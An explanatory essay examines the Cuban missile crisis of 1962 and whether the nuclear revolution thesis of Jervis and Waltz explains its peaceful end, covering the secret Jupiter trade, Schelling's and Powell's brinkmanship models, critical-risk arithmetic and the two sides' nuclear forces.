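# The nuclear revolution thesis and restraint in the Cuban missile crisis

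## The crisis of October 1962 and the dispute over why it ended peacefully

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly shipped to Cuba. It was probably the closest the two countries came to nuclear war. It ended in a compromise. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles, and the US president, John F. Kennedy, publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Historians now agree on most of what happened, but they still disagree about why the crisis ended peacefully.

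One explanation is the nuclear revolution thesis, whose best-known advocate is the political scientist Robert Jervis. It holds that mutual vulnerability to nuclear destruction makes victory impossible and so makes nuclear-armed rivals cautious toward each other, whoever leads them. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can do unacceptable damage to the other, no matter who strikes first. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so this capability depends on the weapons that would survive, not the number the state had before the attack.

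A state with nuclear superiority, meaning a larger or better force than its rival's, can still be vulnerable. Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* that once a state has a retaliatory force that can survive an attack, extra warheads give it "only the illusion of leverage". Other strategists think a larger arsenal still helps a state prevail in a crisis, and cite 1962 as evidence.

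### The deployment and Kennedy's warnings

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba at the start of 1959, and by January 1961 the United States had cut diplomatic relations with his government. In April 1961 about 1,500 US-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and soon surrendered. From November 1961 the CIA ran Operation Mongoose, a secret programme to topple or kill Castro. In 1962 US forces practised removing a dictator named Ortsac, Castro spelled backward, in a Caribbean exercise. These actions gave Khrushchev grounds to expect an invasion, whether or not Kennedy intended one.

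Khrushchev also had to cover a Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. Many Americans had believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, and he had benefited from that belief until Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defense, publicly refuted it in October 1961. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) quotes Gilpatric as saying that American second-strike capability was "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". Khrushchev also resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, though they were obsolete and easy to destroy, and spoke of "throwing a hedgehog down Uncle Sam's pants" in return.

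In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed putting ballistic missiles in Cuba. In the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, only his deputy Anastas Mikoyan openly objected. The plan provided for 36 medium-range missiles, with a range of about 1,770 kilometres, and 24 intermediate-range missiles, with a range of about 4,025 kilometres, but the intermediate-range missiles never reached the island. The Soviets also sent four infantry regiments and about a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. American officials learned of these warheads only in 1992. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the scholarship, concludes that Khrushchev mainly wanted to defend Cuba and correct the missile imbalance, and doubts that either motive would have been enough alone. The wish to defend Cuba does not easily explain what he did. Several aides and Cuban officials urged him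 to announce a conventional arms package and a defence pact, which might well have deterred an invasion. By sending long-range missiles in secret, he gave the United States a reason to attack.

Kennedy faced congressional elections in November and Republican charges that he was timid about Cuba. On 4 September he announced that there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles there, but added, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise" (Teaching American History, *Statement on Cuba*). He repeated the warning on 13 September. The warnings came months too late to prevent the Soviet decision to deploy missiles, and the first medium-range missiles reached Cuba on 9 September. Khrushchev responded to the first statement by sending more short-range nuclear warheads. Kennedy came to regret the warning. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein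 2012) quotes him from the tapes telling his advisers on 16 October, "Last month I should have said we don't care." But he had given the warning, and he thought that doing nothing now would increase the danger.

### Discovery, blockade and speech

American U-2 spy planes might have found the missiles in mid-September, but a small group under McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, halted flights over the middle of Cuba for five weeks. The group did so after one U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August and the Chinese shot down another, which belonged to Taiwan, on 8 September. A U-2 finally photographed the missiles on 14 October, and Bundy told Kennedy on the morning of 16 October. Finding them a month earlier would have left more time for diplomacy, but Kennedy might have faced many missiles ready to fire if they had been found some weeks later.

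Kennedy gathered a group of advisers that became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. It included Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Bundy, and the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy. They deliberated in secret for six days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted an air strike followed by an invasion, and Kennedy himself at first leaned toward a strike. On 20 October, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision* recounts, he cut short a campaign trip and returned to Washington, where he settled on a naval blockade. The next day he checked one last time with General Walter Sweeney of the Tactical Air Command, who confirmed that even a large air strike would destroy only 90 to 95 percent of the missiles.

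The U.S. government called the blockade a "quarantine". According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, a chronology by the State Department's Office of the Historian, a blockade legally assumed a state of war, and calling it a quarantine also let the Organization of American States support it. The blockade could stop further shipments but could not remove anything already in Cuba, so Kennedy kept the air strike and the invasion in reserve.

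Kennedy announced all this on television on the evening of 22 October. He said the United States would regard a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack "requiring a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The Wilson Center points out in its collection of translated Soviet documents that the crisis began for Moscow only with this speech. Kennedy had had six days to think before acting in public, while Khrushchev had to work out his answer with the world watching. Over the next few days some Soviet ships turned back, and the US Navy stopped others, found no offensive weapons and let them through. Work on the missile sites continued, and American forces moved to DEFCON 2, the alert level just short of war.

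### 27 October and the settlement

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long, emotional letter that in effect offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. A second letter the next morning also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. ExComm members suspected that Khrushchev's colleagues had forced the change. Scholars now think that he wrote both letters himself, and that between them he had read a column by the American journalist Walter Lippmann suggesting such a swap.

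That day, Saturday 27 October, a Soviet anti-aircraft crew shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolph Anderson, although Khrushchev had forbidden his forces to fire on these planes. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Castro, sure that the Americans would invade, had dictated a letter urging Khrushchev to launch a full nuclear strike if they did. At sea, American warships were harassing B-59, a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy chose not to attack the battery that had shot down the U-2, although he had earlier said that he would attack any that did so. But he had also told the military to be ready for air strikes and an invasion on 29 or 30 October.

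President Kennedy's formal reply to Khrushchev offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. After the ExComm meeting he met with a handful of advisers, who agreed at Rusk's suggestion that Robert Kennedy would deliver a further message orally. Robert Kennedy saw the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. The fullest contemporary account is Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, has reproduced in translation. Robert Kennedy said that the United States was determined to get rid of the bases in Cuba, if necessary by bombing them, and that the Soviet Union would then surely retaliate somewhere in Europe. He wanted an answer within a day, though he called this "a request, and not an ultimatum". When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, he replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty, but that withdrawing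 the missiles there would take four or five months and the president could say nothing about it in public. Historians have given quite different accounts of how the crisis ended, depending on whether they stress the threat or the concession in this conversation.

Khrushchev accepted on 28 October. Publicly, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles under United Nations supervision, and the United States agreed to lift the blockade and not to attack Cuba. The United States also privately agreed to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. It kept the blockade in place until 20 November because the two sides were still arguing over Soviet bombers in Cuba. The US Air Force dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963. According to the National Security Archive (2023), Air Force leaders did not know about the agreement they were carrying out.

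### How secrecy made a trade look like a victory

Kennedy feared that NATO would see an open trade as the sale of an ally's defences, and that it would ruin him politically. Khrushchev tried to get the promise in writing by sending a private letter that spelled it out, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October. Two records of his dealings that day differ. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), he tells Rusk that the letter did not properly set out what he had said to the ambassador. In Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), he confirms that there was an "understanding" on the bases in Turkey. Dobrynin's version is more believable because it matches what the president's aides later admitted.

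The concealment was thorough. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) reports that Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents and misled each about the terms. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* ran an inside account by two journalists close to Kennedy. It made public Rusk's line about standing "eyeball to eyeball" until the other fellow blinked. It also accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of having "wanted a Munich" because he had favoured trading bases. Kennedy, who had just made such a trade, had pencilled in the accusation himself. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* was published in 1969, after his death. Its editor, the former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, had cut the passages that described the trade as part of the deal. Bundy disclosed the secret assurance in 1988, and Sorensen admitted the cuts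 in 1989.

For a quarter of a century, the public could see an American threat followed by a Soviet retreat, so it was natural to infer that firmness had worked. Even Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's vice president and successor, never learned of the trade. Bernstein raises the speculative but worthwhile question of whether Johnson would have been more flexible over Vietnam had he known. Bundy later wrote that he and his colleagues had misled people into thinking "that it had been enough to stand firm". The Office of the Historian's chronology, now retired, still gives a softer version of the official story, in which Robert Kennedy merely told Dobrynin that the missiles were leaving Turkey anyway.

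Even after the disclosure of the trade, American firmness could explain part of the outcome. Khrushchev's first letter had asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba, and he wrote it while the United States was blockading the island and assembling an invasion force. The Jupiters had little military use, so giving them up hurt Kennedy's political standing but barely reduced security. Still, the trade shows that both sides made concessions.

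### The evidence

The first accounts were memoirs, and those by Kennedy's circle dominated the story into the 1980s. They are useful for things nobody recorded at the time, but the people who wrote them had reputations to protect. Khrushchev's memoirs have the same fault. He claimed that Robert Kennedy warned Dobrynin that the American military might overthrow the president, but Dobrynin's cable, written the night they met, contains only a remark about hotheads among the generals who were "itching for a fight".

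Kennedy's secret recordings of many of the ExComm meetings are better evidence, because they preserve what advisers said before anyone knew how the crisis would end. The Kennedy Library began releasing transcripts in 1987, and the tapes discredited much of the early legend. But Kennedy knew he was being recorded, and a recording of an argument does not always reveal the motive behind it.

Nothing comparable exists for the Kremlin. Soviet records began to emerge in the late 1980s, and conferences that brought together American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the crisis filled some gaps. At one of these, in Havana in 1992, General Anatoly Gribkov astonished McNamara by revealing the short-range nuclear warheads. Russia released more military documents in 2022. Access remains patchy, so claims about Khrushchev's reasoning generally deserve less confidence than claims about Kennedy's.

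### The competing explanations

There are at least four explanations of the peaceful ending. The first is mainly the danger of nuclear war. Kennedy and Khrushchev both saw that a war would destroy what they were trying to protect, and both gave ground. Preble and Ruiz lean toward this explanation of Kennedy's behavior, though they also give chance a large role. The second is the leaders' skill, above all Kennedy's. This was the theme of the early memoirs and is still a common view; the Council on Foreign Relations lists his handling of the crisis among the ten best decisions in US foreign policy. The third is American military advantage. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who sat in on ExComm meetings, thought that nuclear preponderance had made the Soviets back off, while Morgan emphasizes the conventional forces that the United States could mass so close to its own shores. The fourth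 is luck. Morgan calls the outcome a "lucky draw" and thinks that an invasion would probably have led to the use of nuclear weapons. Most historians combine these explanations, but it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

The weighting matters because people use the 1962 crisis to settle a larger argument. A structural explanation attributes the outcome to the situation and incentives that any leader would have faced. If that is right, other leaders would probably have stopped too, and future rivals who share a comparable danger have some reason to expect restraint from each other. The crisis is more often used as evidence for the opposite view, that people and organizations decide between war and peace. The most influential source of that reading is Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), which traces much of what both governments did to organizational routine and internal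 bargaining. If this view is right, the peaceful ending depended on who held office that month and how their subordinates behaved, and it gives much less reason to expect restraint in the next crisis.

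## How mutual vulnerability is supposed to restrain leaders

The idea that mutual vulnerability restrains leaders is almost as old as the bomb. In November 1945 the economist Jacob Viner suggested that governments and their publics might resolve to avoid war once everybody understood that it could bring atomic attacks. The military establishment had until then existed chiefly to win wars, but the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". Only the United States had the bomb at the time, so both men were anticipating mutual vulnerability.

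Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis later turned this into a theory of how states behave. Waltz set out his version in 1981, while arguing that the spread of nuclear weapons might do more good than harm, and returned to it in 1990. Jervis gave the fullest statement in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In *Book Review Roundtable*, a collection of essays on that book thirty years later, Gavin writes that many scholars have since challenged it.

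Waltz and Jervis differ on some points, but both argue that neither side can win an all-out nuclear war and that leaders can see this beforehand. They reason that because any fighting between the two sides might escalate into such a war, leaders avoid fighting and look for a settlement when a confrontation does occur.

### Why neither side can win

Jervis opened his book with the claim that "no one can win an all-out nuclear war". He meant a war between states that both have second-strike capability. In earlier wars, an army generally had to defeat the enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities. A state whose nuclear missiles have survived can destroy those cities even while it is losing. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four recent books that attack the thesis, points out that plenty of pre-nuclear wars devastated the loser, but a nuclear war would devastate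 the winner too.

Paul Nitze and Colin Gray, two American strategists, argued that a state could still win a nuclear war by coming out of it in better shape than its enemy. Jervis thought this was the wrong test. A state that lost forty cities while its enemy lost eighty would be ahead, but its surviving leaders would surely wish they had conceded whatever the quarrel was about.

It takes few weapons to do this much damage. Charles Glaser, another advocate of the thesis, estimates in Gavin's roundtable that a retaliating state needs to hit between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down the other society. If it had 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, it would have 50 left. An attacker therefore has to destroy almost all of the defender's warheads, and the defender can make this harder by building more weapons or making them mobile. Jervis concluded that mutual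 assured destruction, or MAD, was "a fact, not a policy", meaning that both societies could be destroyed whatever their generals planned. But Albert Wohlstetter had warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that keeping enough weapons safe from attack would take sustained effort. Long (2025) argues in *Variable MADness* that by the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared they could not keep up that effort.

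### Why leaders should see the ruin coming

The damage a war would do can restrain leaders only if they foresee it. Leaders have often gone to war expecting a much better result than they got, and Waltz (1981) explains in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* why they are unlikely to make that mistake with nuclear war. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although each thought the two sides' forces were about even. Japan's plan in 1941 could succeed only if several unlikely things happened in a row. Waltz quotes the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that exact knowledge of the two sides' strength would do most to prevent a fight, but that fighting is often the only way to get it.

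To predict the result of a conventional war, a leader must judge generals, morale, supplies and the loyalty of allies. Predicting the result of a nuclear war takes only a rough estimate of how many warheads would get through, and large errors do not matter. Waltz imagines a government asking whether it would lose one city, two, or perhaps ten. He argues that leaders facing such questions stop thinking about running risks and start worrying about how to avoid them.

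Scholars call this the crystal ball effect, after a thought experiment about the First World War. If the emperors and ministers of August 1914 could have seen the Europe of 1918 in a crystal ball, with millions dead and their own empires gone, most would probably have drawn back. Leaders in the nuclear age already know roughly what a nuclear war would do to their countries.

Uncertainty also affects leaders differently in nuclear and conventional wars. A leader who is unsure whether he will win a conventional war may gamble, because even a defeated country usually survives. In a nuclear war, he cannot be sure that his country will survive. Waltz contrasts Britain and France, which blundered into the Crimean War in 1854 with vague aims because they expected an easy victory, with Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" he asks. But he does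 not discuss how Kennedy or Khrushchev reasoned. He infers their caution from the outcome, so the crisis illustrates his argument but does not test it.

Because restraint requires so little foresight, Waltz did not think it depended on wise leaders. He later wrote in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that having nuclear weapons "overwhelms the character of the states that possess them". This purely structural explanation does not account for leaders who know what a nuclear war would do but misjudge which actions lead toward one. Khrushchev knew that nuclear war would ruin the Soviet Union, yet he secretly shipped missiles to Cuba.

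Waltz credited the long peace after 1945 to both nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two great powers, each relying mainly on its own strength and quite sure who its enemy was. He thought this division reduced miscalculation even without nuclear weapons. Both causes were present in October 1962, so the crisis cannot show how much the weapons alone contributed.

### Why a small war is dangerous too

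If both sides know that neither would choose an all-out war, each might feel free to fight a small conventional one. Glenn Snyder, an American deterrence theorist, described this problem in 1965, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox. President Dwight Eisenhower had already raised the idea in May 1958, though he was sceptical of it, when he told his National Security Council that someone had called mutual deterrence an umbrella under which states could fight small wars, even in the NATO area.

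The defenders reply that nobody can be sure of keeping a war small. Glaser accepts the paradox as a relative claim, that conventional war becomes more likely as the chance of nuclear escalation falls. If that chance were zero, nuclear weapons would do nothing to prevent conventional war. But it never is zero, because a state might launch a few weapons deliberately or by accident. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in the same roundtable, similarly describes Jervis as arguing that a threat of all-out war need not be believable to deter, because such a war might grow out of more limited moves even when both sides were trying to avoid it.

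So the restraint depends on leaders having imperfect control. Avey argues that if states were perfectly rational and had complete command of their forces, an adversary would never believe they would commit suicide by using nuclear weapons, and both sides could fight a conventional war. Jervis accepted this in his reply to the roundtable, where he treated some possibility of inadvertent war as necessary for deterrence, provided the probability is not too high.

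Waltz worried less about what would happen once shooting started, because he thought nuclear states would probably de-escalate, each fearing the other's next and larger warhead. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) lists the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon among the errors that give nuclear weapons a bad name. A leader who shared this confidence would have less reason to fear a limited war, so Jervis's version better explains why leaders would avoid fighting altogether.

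Some evidence suggests that fear of losing control matters. India and Pakistan fought a war in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. A widely used dataset counts it as the only war between two nuclear-armed states. Avey draws on research by Mark Bell and Julia MacDonald, who found that the danger of inadvertent escalation was low because of where the fighting took place, how India controlled its weapons, and how clearly the two governments could communicate their limits. India also held back from widening the war, which would have increased the danger.

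Avey uses the same idea to explain why states without nuclear weapons have sometimes attacked states that have them. The critics Keir Lieber and Daryl Press see these attacks as a reason to doubt that fear of escalation prevents wars. Avey plausibly answers that when only one side has nuclear weapons, it has no nuclear first strike to fear, so it is under less pressure to put its weapons on alert, and a false alarm is less likely to set off a nuclear exchange. But Kargil is only one small war, so it is weak support, and it also fits Snyder's paradox without Jervis's argument.

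### What Jervis predicted, and what the crisis does to his predictions

Jervis derived five predictions. The superpowers will stay at peace and will seldom have crises. Neither will push a bargaining advantage as far as it could. The status quo will be fairly easy to defend. Having more missiles or a stronger army will do little to help either side get its way in a dispute.

Crises should be rare because a challenger has to make the first dangerous move, usually against a state that cares more about keeping what it has than the challenger does about taking it. Even a small demand makes the defender worry that more will follow. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose research Avey cites, found that nuclear weapons help states to deter but not to compel. Leaders who understand this should see little to gain from starting a crisis.

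The 1962 crisis is hard to reconcile with this prediction. It followed several years of confrontation over Berlin, so it was not an isolated event, and the dispute was about nuclear weapons themselves. If extra missiles bring no advantage once both sides can retaliate, Khrushchev had little reason to send missiles to Cuba to correct an imbalance, and Kennedy had little military reason to risk war over them. Either the two leaders thought the nuclear balance mattered, or they thought their rivals, allies and voters believed it did. In both cases, nuclear weapons helped cause the crisis that they are supposed to have contained.

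Defenders can answer that the theory requires mutual second-strike capability, which did not yet exist during the crisis. Austin Long, in Gavin's roundtable, reads Jervis as dating a truly survivable Soviet force to some point between 1962 and 1972. If the Soviet Union was still vulnerable to a disarming strike in October 1962, the crisis does not refute the theory, but its peaceful ending cannot cleanly confirm it either. A defender who wants to cite that ending as evidence has to argue that a less than secure Soviet force was enough to frighten Washington.

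The prediction about the status quo initially seems to fit better, since Khrushchev tried to change the situation and had to withdraw, but it is hard to say which side was defending the status quo. Khrushchev could claim to be protecting an ally from invasion and doing no more than the United States had done in Turkey. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Avey quotes, makes the general point that what one side considers "an innocent deterrent" may look to the other like an attempt to force a change. When both sides see themselves as the defender, both have a reason to hold out.

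The prediction of peace held in 1962, and even the critics Avey reviews grant that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. Statistical studies that control for other causes of war have more mixed results. The other two predictions are about bargaining during a crisis, so the fact that this crisis occurred does not count against them.

d'Ambruoso, in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, defends a narrower thesis. He concedes that crises have been less rare than Jervis expected, but argues that they stay below a certain intensity. As a crisis deepens, leaders become more eager to get out of it, and will accept even an embarrassing settlement. This version fits 1962 better, because it allows leaders to stumble into danger and requires only that they stop. Its main support is that no nuclear crisis has yet run out of control. There have been few serious ones, however,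 and a run of luck would have left the same record.

### How small a chance of war is enough

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the restraint could be. Suppose that a leader in a crisis can either stand firm or concede. Let W be the value of winning, C the value of conceding and D the value of disaster, with W the best of these and D the worst. Let p be the probability that standing firm ends in disaster. If there is no disaster, assume that the other side gives way. Standing firm is then worth (1 − p)W + pD on average, and conceding is worth C. So standing firm pays only if

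(1 − p)W + pD > C

The left side equals W − p(W − D), so the condition becomes p(W − D) < W − C, and therefore

p < (W − C)/(W − D)

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which standing firm is still better than conceding. The numerator is what the leader gains by winning instead of conceding, and the denominator is how much worse disaster is than winning. When disaster is bad enough, the denominator is far larger than the numerator, so the critical risk is very small.

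| Situation | W | C | D | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding is a modest setback | 1 | −1 | −100 | 2/101, about 2% |
| Conceding costs much more | 1 | −5 | −100 | 6/101, about 6% |
| The disaster is a limited conventional defeat | 1 | −1 | −5 | 2/6, about 33% |
| Nuclear war would do half the damage | 1 | −1 | −50 | 2/51, about 4% |
| A compromise worth 0 replaces conceding | 1 | 0 | −100 | 1/101, about 1% |

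These values are invented, and no leader calculates this way, but they show that leaders can be restrained without thinking war likely. In the first row, a leader who put the chance of disaster at only 3 percent would do better to concede. If the worst outcome were a limited conventional defeat, the same leader could reasonably stand firm at a risk of 30 percent. Waltz was describing this difference when he wrote that countries risk war more readily if they expect defeat to bring limited damage.

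A leader with more to lose by conceding will accept a higher risk, but still only about 6 percent, as the second row shows. Restraint would disappear only if conceding were nearly as bad as nuclear war. A ruler who expects to lose power or his life by backing down might see it that way, but political embarrassment alone should not be enough.

The last row shows why settlements matter. If a leader who faces a loss of 5 is offered a compromise worth 0, the critical risk falls from about 6 percent to about 1 percent. The offer does not change the danger of war, but it gives the leader a reason to stop at a much lower level of danger. On this reasoning, the American promises about Cuba and Turkey rewarded Khrushchev for withdrawing and also made withdrawal sensible at a smaller chance of war.

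All of this concerns the risk that leaders perceive. A leader who is convinced that the other side will back down, and that nothing can go wrong in the meantime, puts p at zero and stands firm however terrible D may be. Restraint therefore requires leaders both to foresee the ruin and to believe that the crisis could lead to it.

Both sides of the debate over nuclear superiority could cite the fourth row. If a larger arsenal lets one side destroy many of the other's weapons and so halve the damage it would suffer, its critical risk rises from about 2 percent to about 4 percent. Jervis could call this increase trivial, because a leader should still give way at a very small chance of war. But the critical risk has doubled, and even a small difference could matter if the winner of a crisis is whoever can bear slightly more danger. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told colleagues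 in 1969 that he doubted a president's resolve in a crisis would be unaffected by how much damage the Soviet Union could do in return.

### Bargaining by risk

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, began from the same premise as Jervis, that all-out war would be a catastrophe for both sides, and asked how a state could still get its way. A threat to start such a war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a state can take a step that makes war more likely without choosing war, then leave the other side to end the danger by yielding. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance."

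Thomas Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope. Each step down the slope makes a slip more likely, and nobody knows exactly where the slip will come, whereas a person on a cliff edge can look down and decide whether to jump. If two people are roped together on the slope, one can put pressure on the other by moving further down. The 1962 blockade was partly a step of this kind, since it brought American warships and Soviet vessels together at sea.

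Kennedy knew the argument before the Cuban crisis. In July 1961, during the confrontation over West Berlin, he read a paper by Schelling, which Gavin describes. NATO could not defend the city with conventional forces. Schelling doubted that an early threat of general war would be believed, and thought that using nuclear weapons to win the local battle would serve little purpose. He argued that any nuclear strike should instead "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", and that destroying the target would be incidental to the message. Bundy noted on the document that it had made a "deep impression" on the president.

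Gavin warns that the Soviets might mistake a strike meant as a signal for the start of a full attack, and launch their own weapons before they lost them. A president who foresaw this would again have to choose between striking massively and not striking at all. This objection is strongest against nuclear strikes and weaker against milder steps such as an alert or a naval confrontation, though the other side can misread these as well.

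The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models, notably in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990). In these models, two states take turns choosing whether to quit or escalate, and each escalation raises the chance that the crisis will slip into nuclear war. A state's resolve, or critical risk, is the greatest risk it would run rather than quit. When both states know each other's limits, the one that tolerates more risk prevails. If one state's limit is 2 percent and the other's is 6, for example, the first can see that it would eventually have to quit, so it concedes at once and neither runs any risk of war.

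Dangerous crises occur in Powell's models because neither side knows how much risk the other will accept. Each can hope the other is less resolute than it seems, and each has an incentive to look more resolute than it is. The more resolute side still has the advantage, but it can lose if it overestimates its opponent's resolve and backs down too early.

Risk then accumulates. If each step carries a separate 2 percent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, which leaves about an 18 percent chance of disaster. Although no single step looks reckless, the total risk is three times what even the more resolute state in the example would have accepted at the outset.

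States can get this far because the risk they have already survived no longer counts. At each step, a leader weighs only the next 2 percent risk of disaster against the chance that the other side will yield. For a side that values conceding at −5, the other side yielding is 6 better than conceding, and disaster is 95 worse. If q is the chance that the next step makes the other side yield, and the leader will concede if it does not, the step is worth taking when 0.98 × 6 × q is greater than 0.02 × 95, or when q is above about one in three. If leaders estimated this chance accurately, few crises would reach a tenth step. Long and dangerous crises happen when both sides keep overestimating how close the other is to yielding.

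In most accounts of this kind, nerve decides the outcome and military strength hardly matters. Powell modified that view in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), arguing that a state that commits more force is more likely to prevail if the conflict stays limited, but also raises the risk that it will escalate. Glaser mentions this work when he suggests that Jervis may have played down conventional forces too much. Powell's argument is relevant to 1962, when the United States had a large conventional advantage around Cuba but could not use it without increasing the risk of nuclear war.

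### If both sides compete in taking risks

Jervis drew on Schelling, but his thesis is hard to reconcile with Schelling's account. Avey identifies two problems. First, if both sides respond to mutual vulnerability by deliberately raising the risk of war, vulnerability makes war more likely. Schelling even considered limited conventional war as a way to raise the risk of a larger one, whereas the thesis says nuclear-armed states will avoid limited wars too. Second, if the defender of the status quo usually has more resolve, it is unclear why the defender would need to take risks, or why a challenger would expect risk-taking to work.

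Avey draws partly on "Waltzing to Armageddon?", the historian Marc Trachtenberg's review of Waltz's argument in *The National Interest*. According to Trachtenberg, Waltz thinks that nuclear states will be extremely reluctant to confront each other. But a leader who knows that the other side is reluctant has an incentive to push harder and take more risks, and both sides can reason this way at the same time.

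The critical-risk formula gives each side a limit on risk beyond which it should stop. A low limit seems to favor restraint, but a bolder opponent can exploit it. Whether the formula leads to caution or brinkmanship depends on whether a leader who sees the danger rising tries to reduce it or waits for the other side to do so.

Defenders answer that leaders do not have to create the danger. Avey borrows Schelling's image of people in a boat, who will fear drowning in a rough sea even if nobody rocks the boat. A crisis between nuclear powers is already dangerous because armed forces go on alert, commanders follow procedures that few politicians have studied, and tired people have to interpret incomplete information. Leaders who fear this kind of escalation have a reason to be careful even when neither side is trying to frighten the other. The thesis therefore does not depend on competitive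 risk-taking, and Avey thinks it should treat such competition as one possible consequence of vulnerability rather than as part of the theory's core.

He adds that the fear varies over time. In peacetime, leaders are busy with other things and know little about how their nuclear forces would operate in an emergency. They may think they can frustrate a rival without a direct clash. As war comes closer, they discover what their orders set in motion, which repeatedly surprised American leaders in 1962. This would explain why leaders get into crises when their fear is low and get out of them as it grows.

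There are good objections to this answer. It requires leaders who lack full control over their forces but keep enough to stop in time, a condition Avey admits is hard to meet. Brendan Green, one of the critics he reviews, asks why the irrational processes that are supposed to make escalation frightening in a crisis would not also threaten deterrence in peacetime. Green also warns that an opponent might decide that escalation is controllable and press ahead. Leaders who fear losing their weapons to a first strike may also put them on alert, which increases the danger they fear.

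Avey's revision also makes the thesis harder to test. Defenders of the thesis can explain the start of a crisis by saying that fear was low, and its peaceful end by saying that fear had grown. Testing these explanations requires evidence beyond the outcome of what the leaders feared, when they came to fear it, and whether they responded by making concessions and restraining their own forces or by holding out in the hope that the other side would yield first.

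## How vulnerable the two sides were in 1962

The nuclear revolution thesis applies only where both sides are vulnerable. The Soviet Union certainly was in October 1962. American vulnerability is harder to judge because it depends on how many Soviet weapons would have survived an American first strike and reached their targets. Nobody knew this at the time, and the records released since do not settle it.

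### The weapons each side could use

Bernstein puts the American stockpile in October 1962 at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet stockpile at about 3,000. These totals are a poor guide to vulnerability because most of the American weapons were for the battlefield, such as artillery shells and land mines, and most of the Soviet ones could not reach the United States.

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a paper presented at the Wilson Center, Norris (2012) tried to count the nuclear weapons each side could have fired at the other. He estimates that the United States, at full readiness, could have sent about 3,500 against the Soviet Union. A Soviet first strike could not have destroyed them all, because seven submarines carried 112 Polaris missiles and, by early November, the Air Force was launching 75 nuclear-armed B-52 bombers a day on airborne alert. The United States could therefore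 have wrecked the Soviet Union even if the Soviets had struck first.

The Soviet Union had perhaps 300 to 320 weapons that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The missiles in Cuba added a few more.

| Soviet force able to reach the United States | Outside Cuba | In Cuba on 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | About 42 | None |
| Medium-range missiles | None | 6 to 8 operational |
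| Submarine missiles | None that played a role | None |
| Bombers | About 160 aircraft with 270 weapons | 6 bombs, with the aircraft still in crates |

Intercontinental missiles were the Soviet weapons most likely to reach the United States, because nothing could shoot them down. A historian of the Soviet rocket forces puts their number at 42. Thirty-six were SS-7s. Crews could fire those in silos within 5 to 15 minutes, but those on open pads took about three hours. The other six were SS-6s, which took about twenty hours to prepare. Two of the SS-6s were reserve missiles for the space programme that crews armed during the crisis. The real number may have been lower. Bernstein cites a Soviet general who said in 1989 that there had been only "about twenty" launchers.

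Bombers carried most of the Soviet weapons, but they would have had to fly over the Arctic into American and Canadian air defences. Norris thinks that interceptors, many of them carrying nuclear missiles, would probably have stopped every bomber. Soviet submarines had to come within a few hundred kilometres of the American coast to fire their missiles, and Norris finds that no missile-carrying submarine played a part in the crisis.

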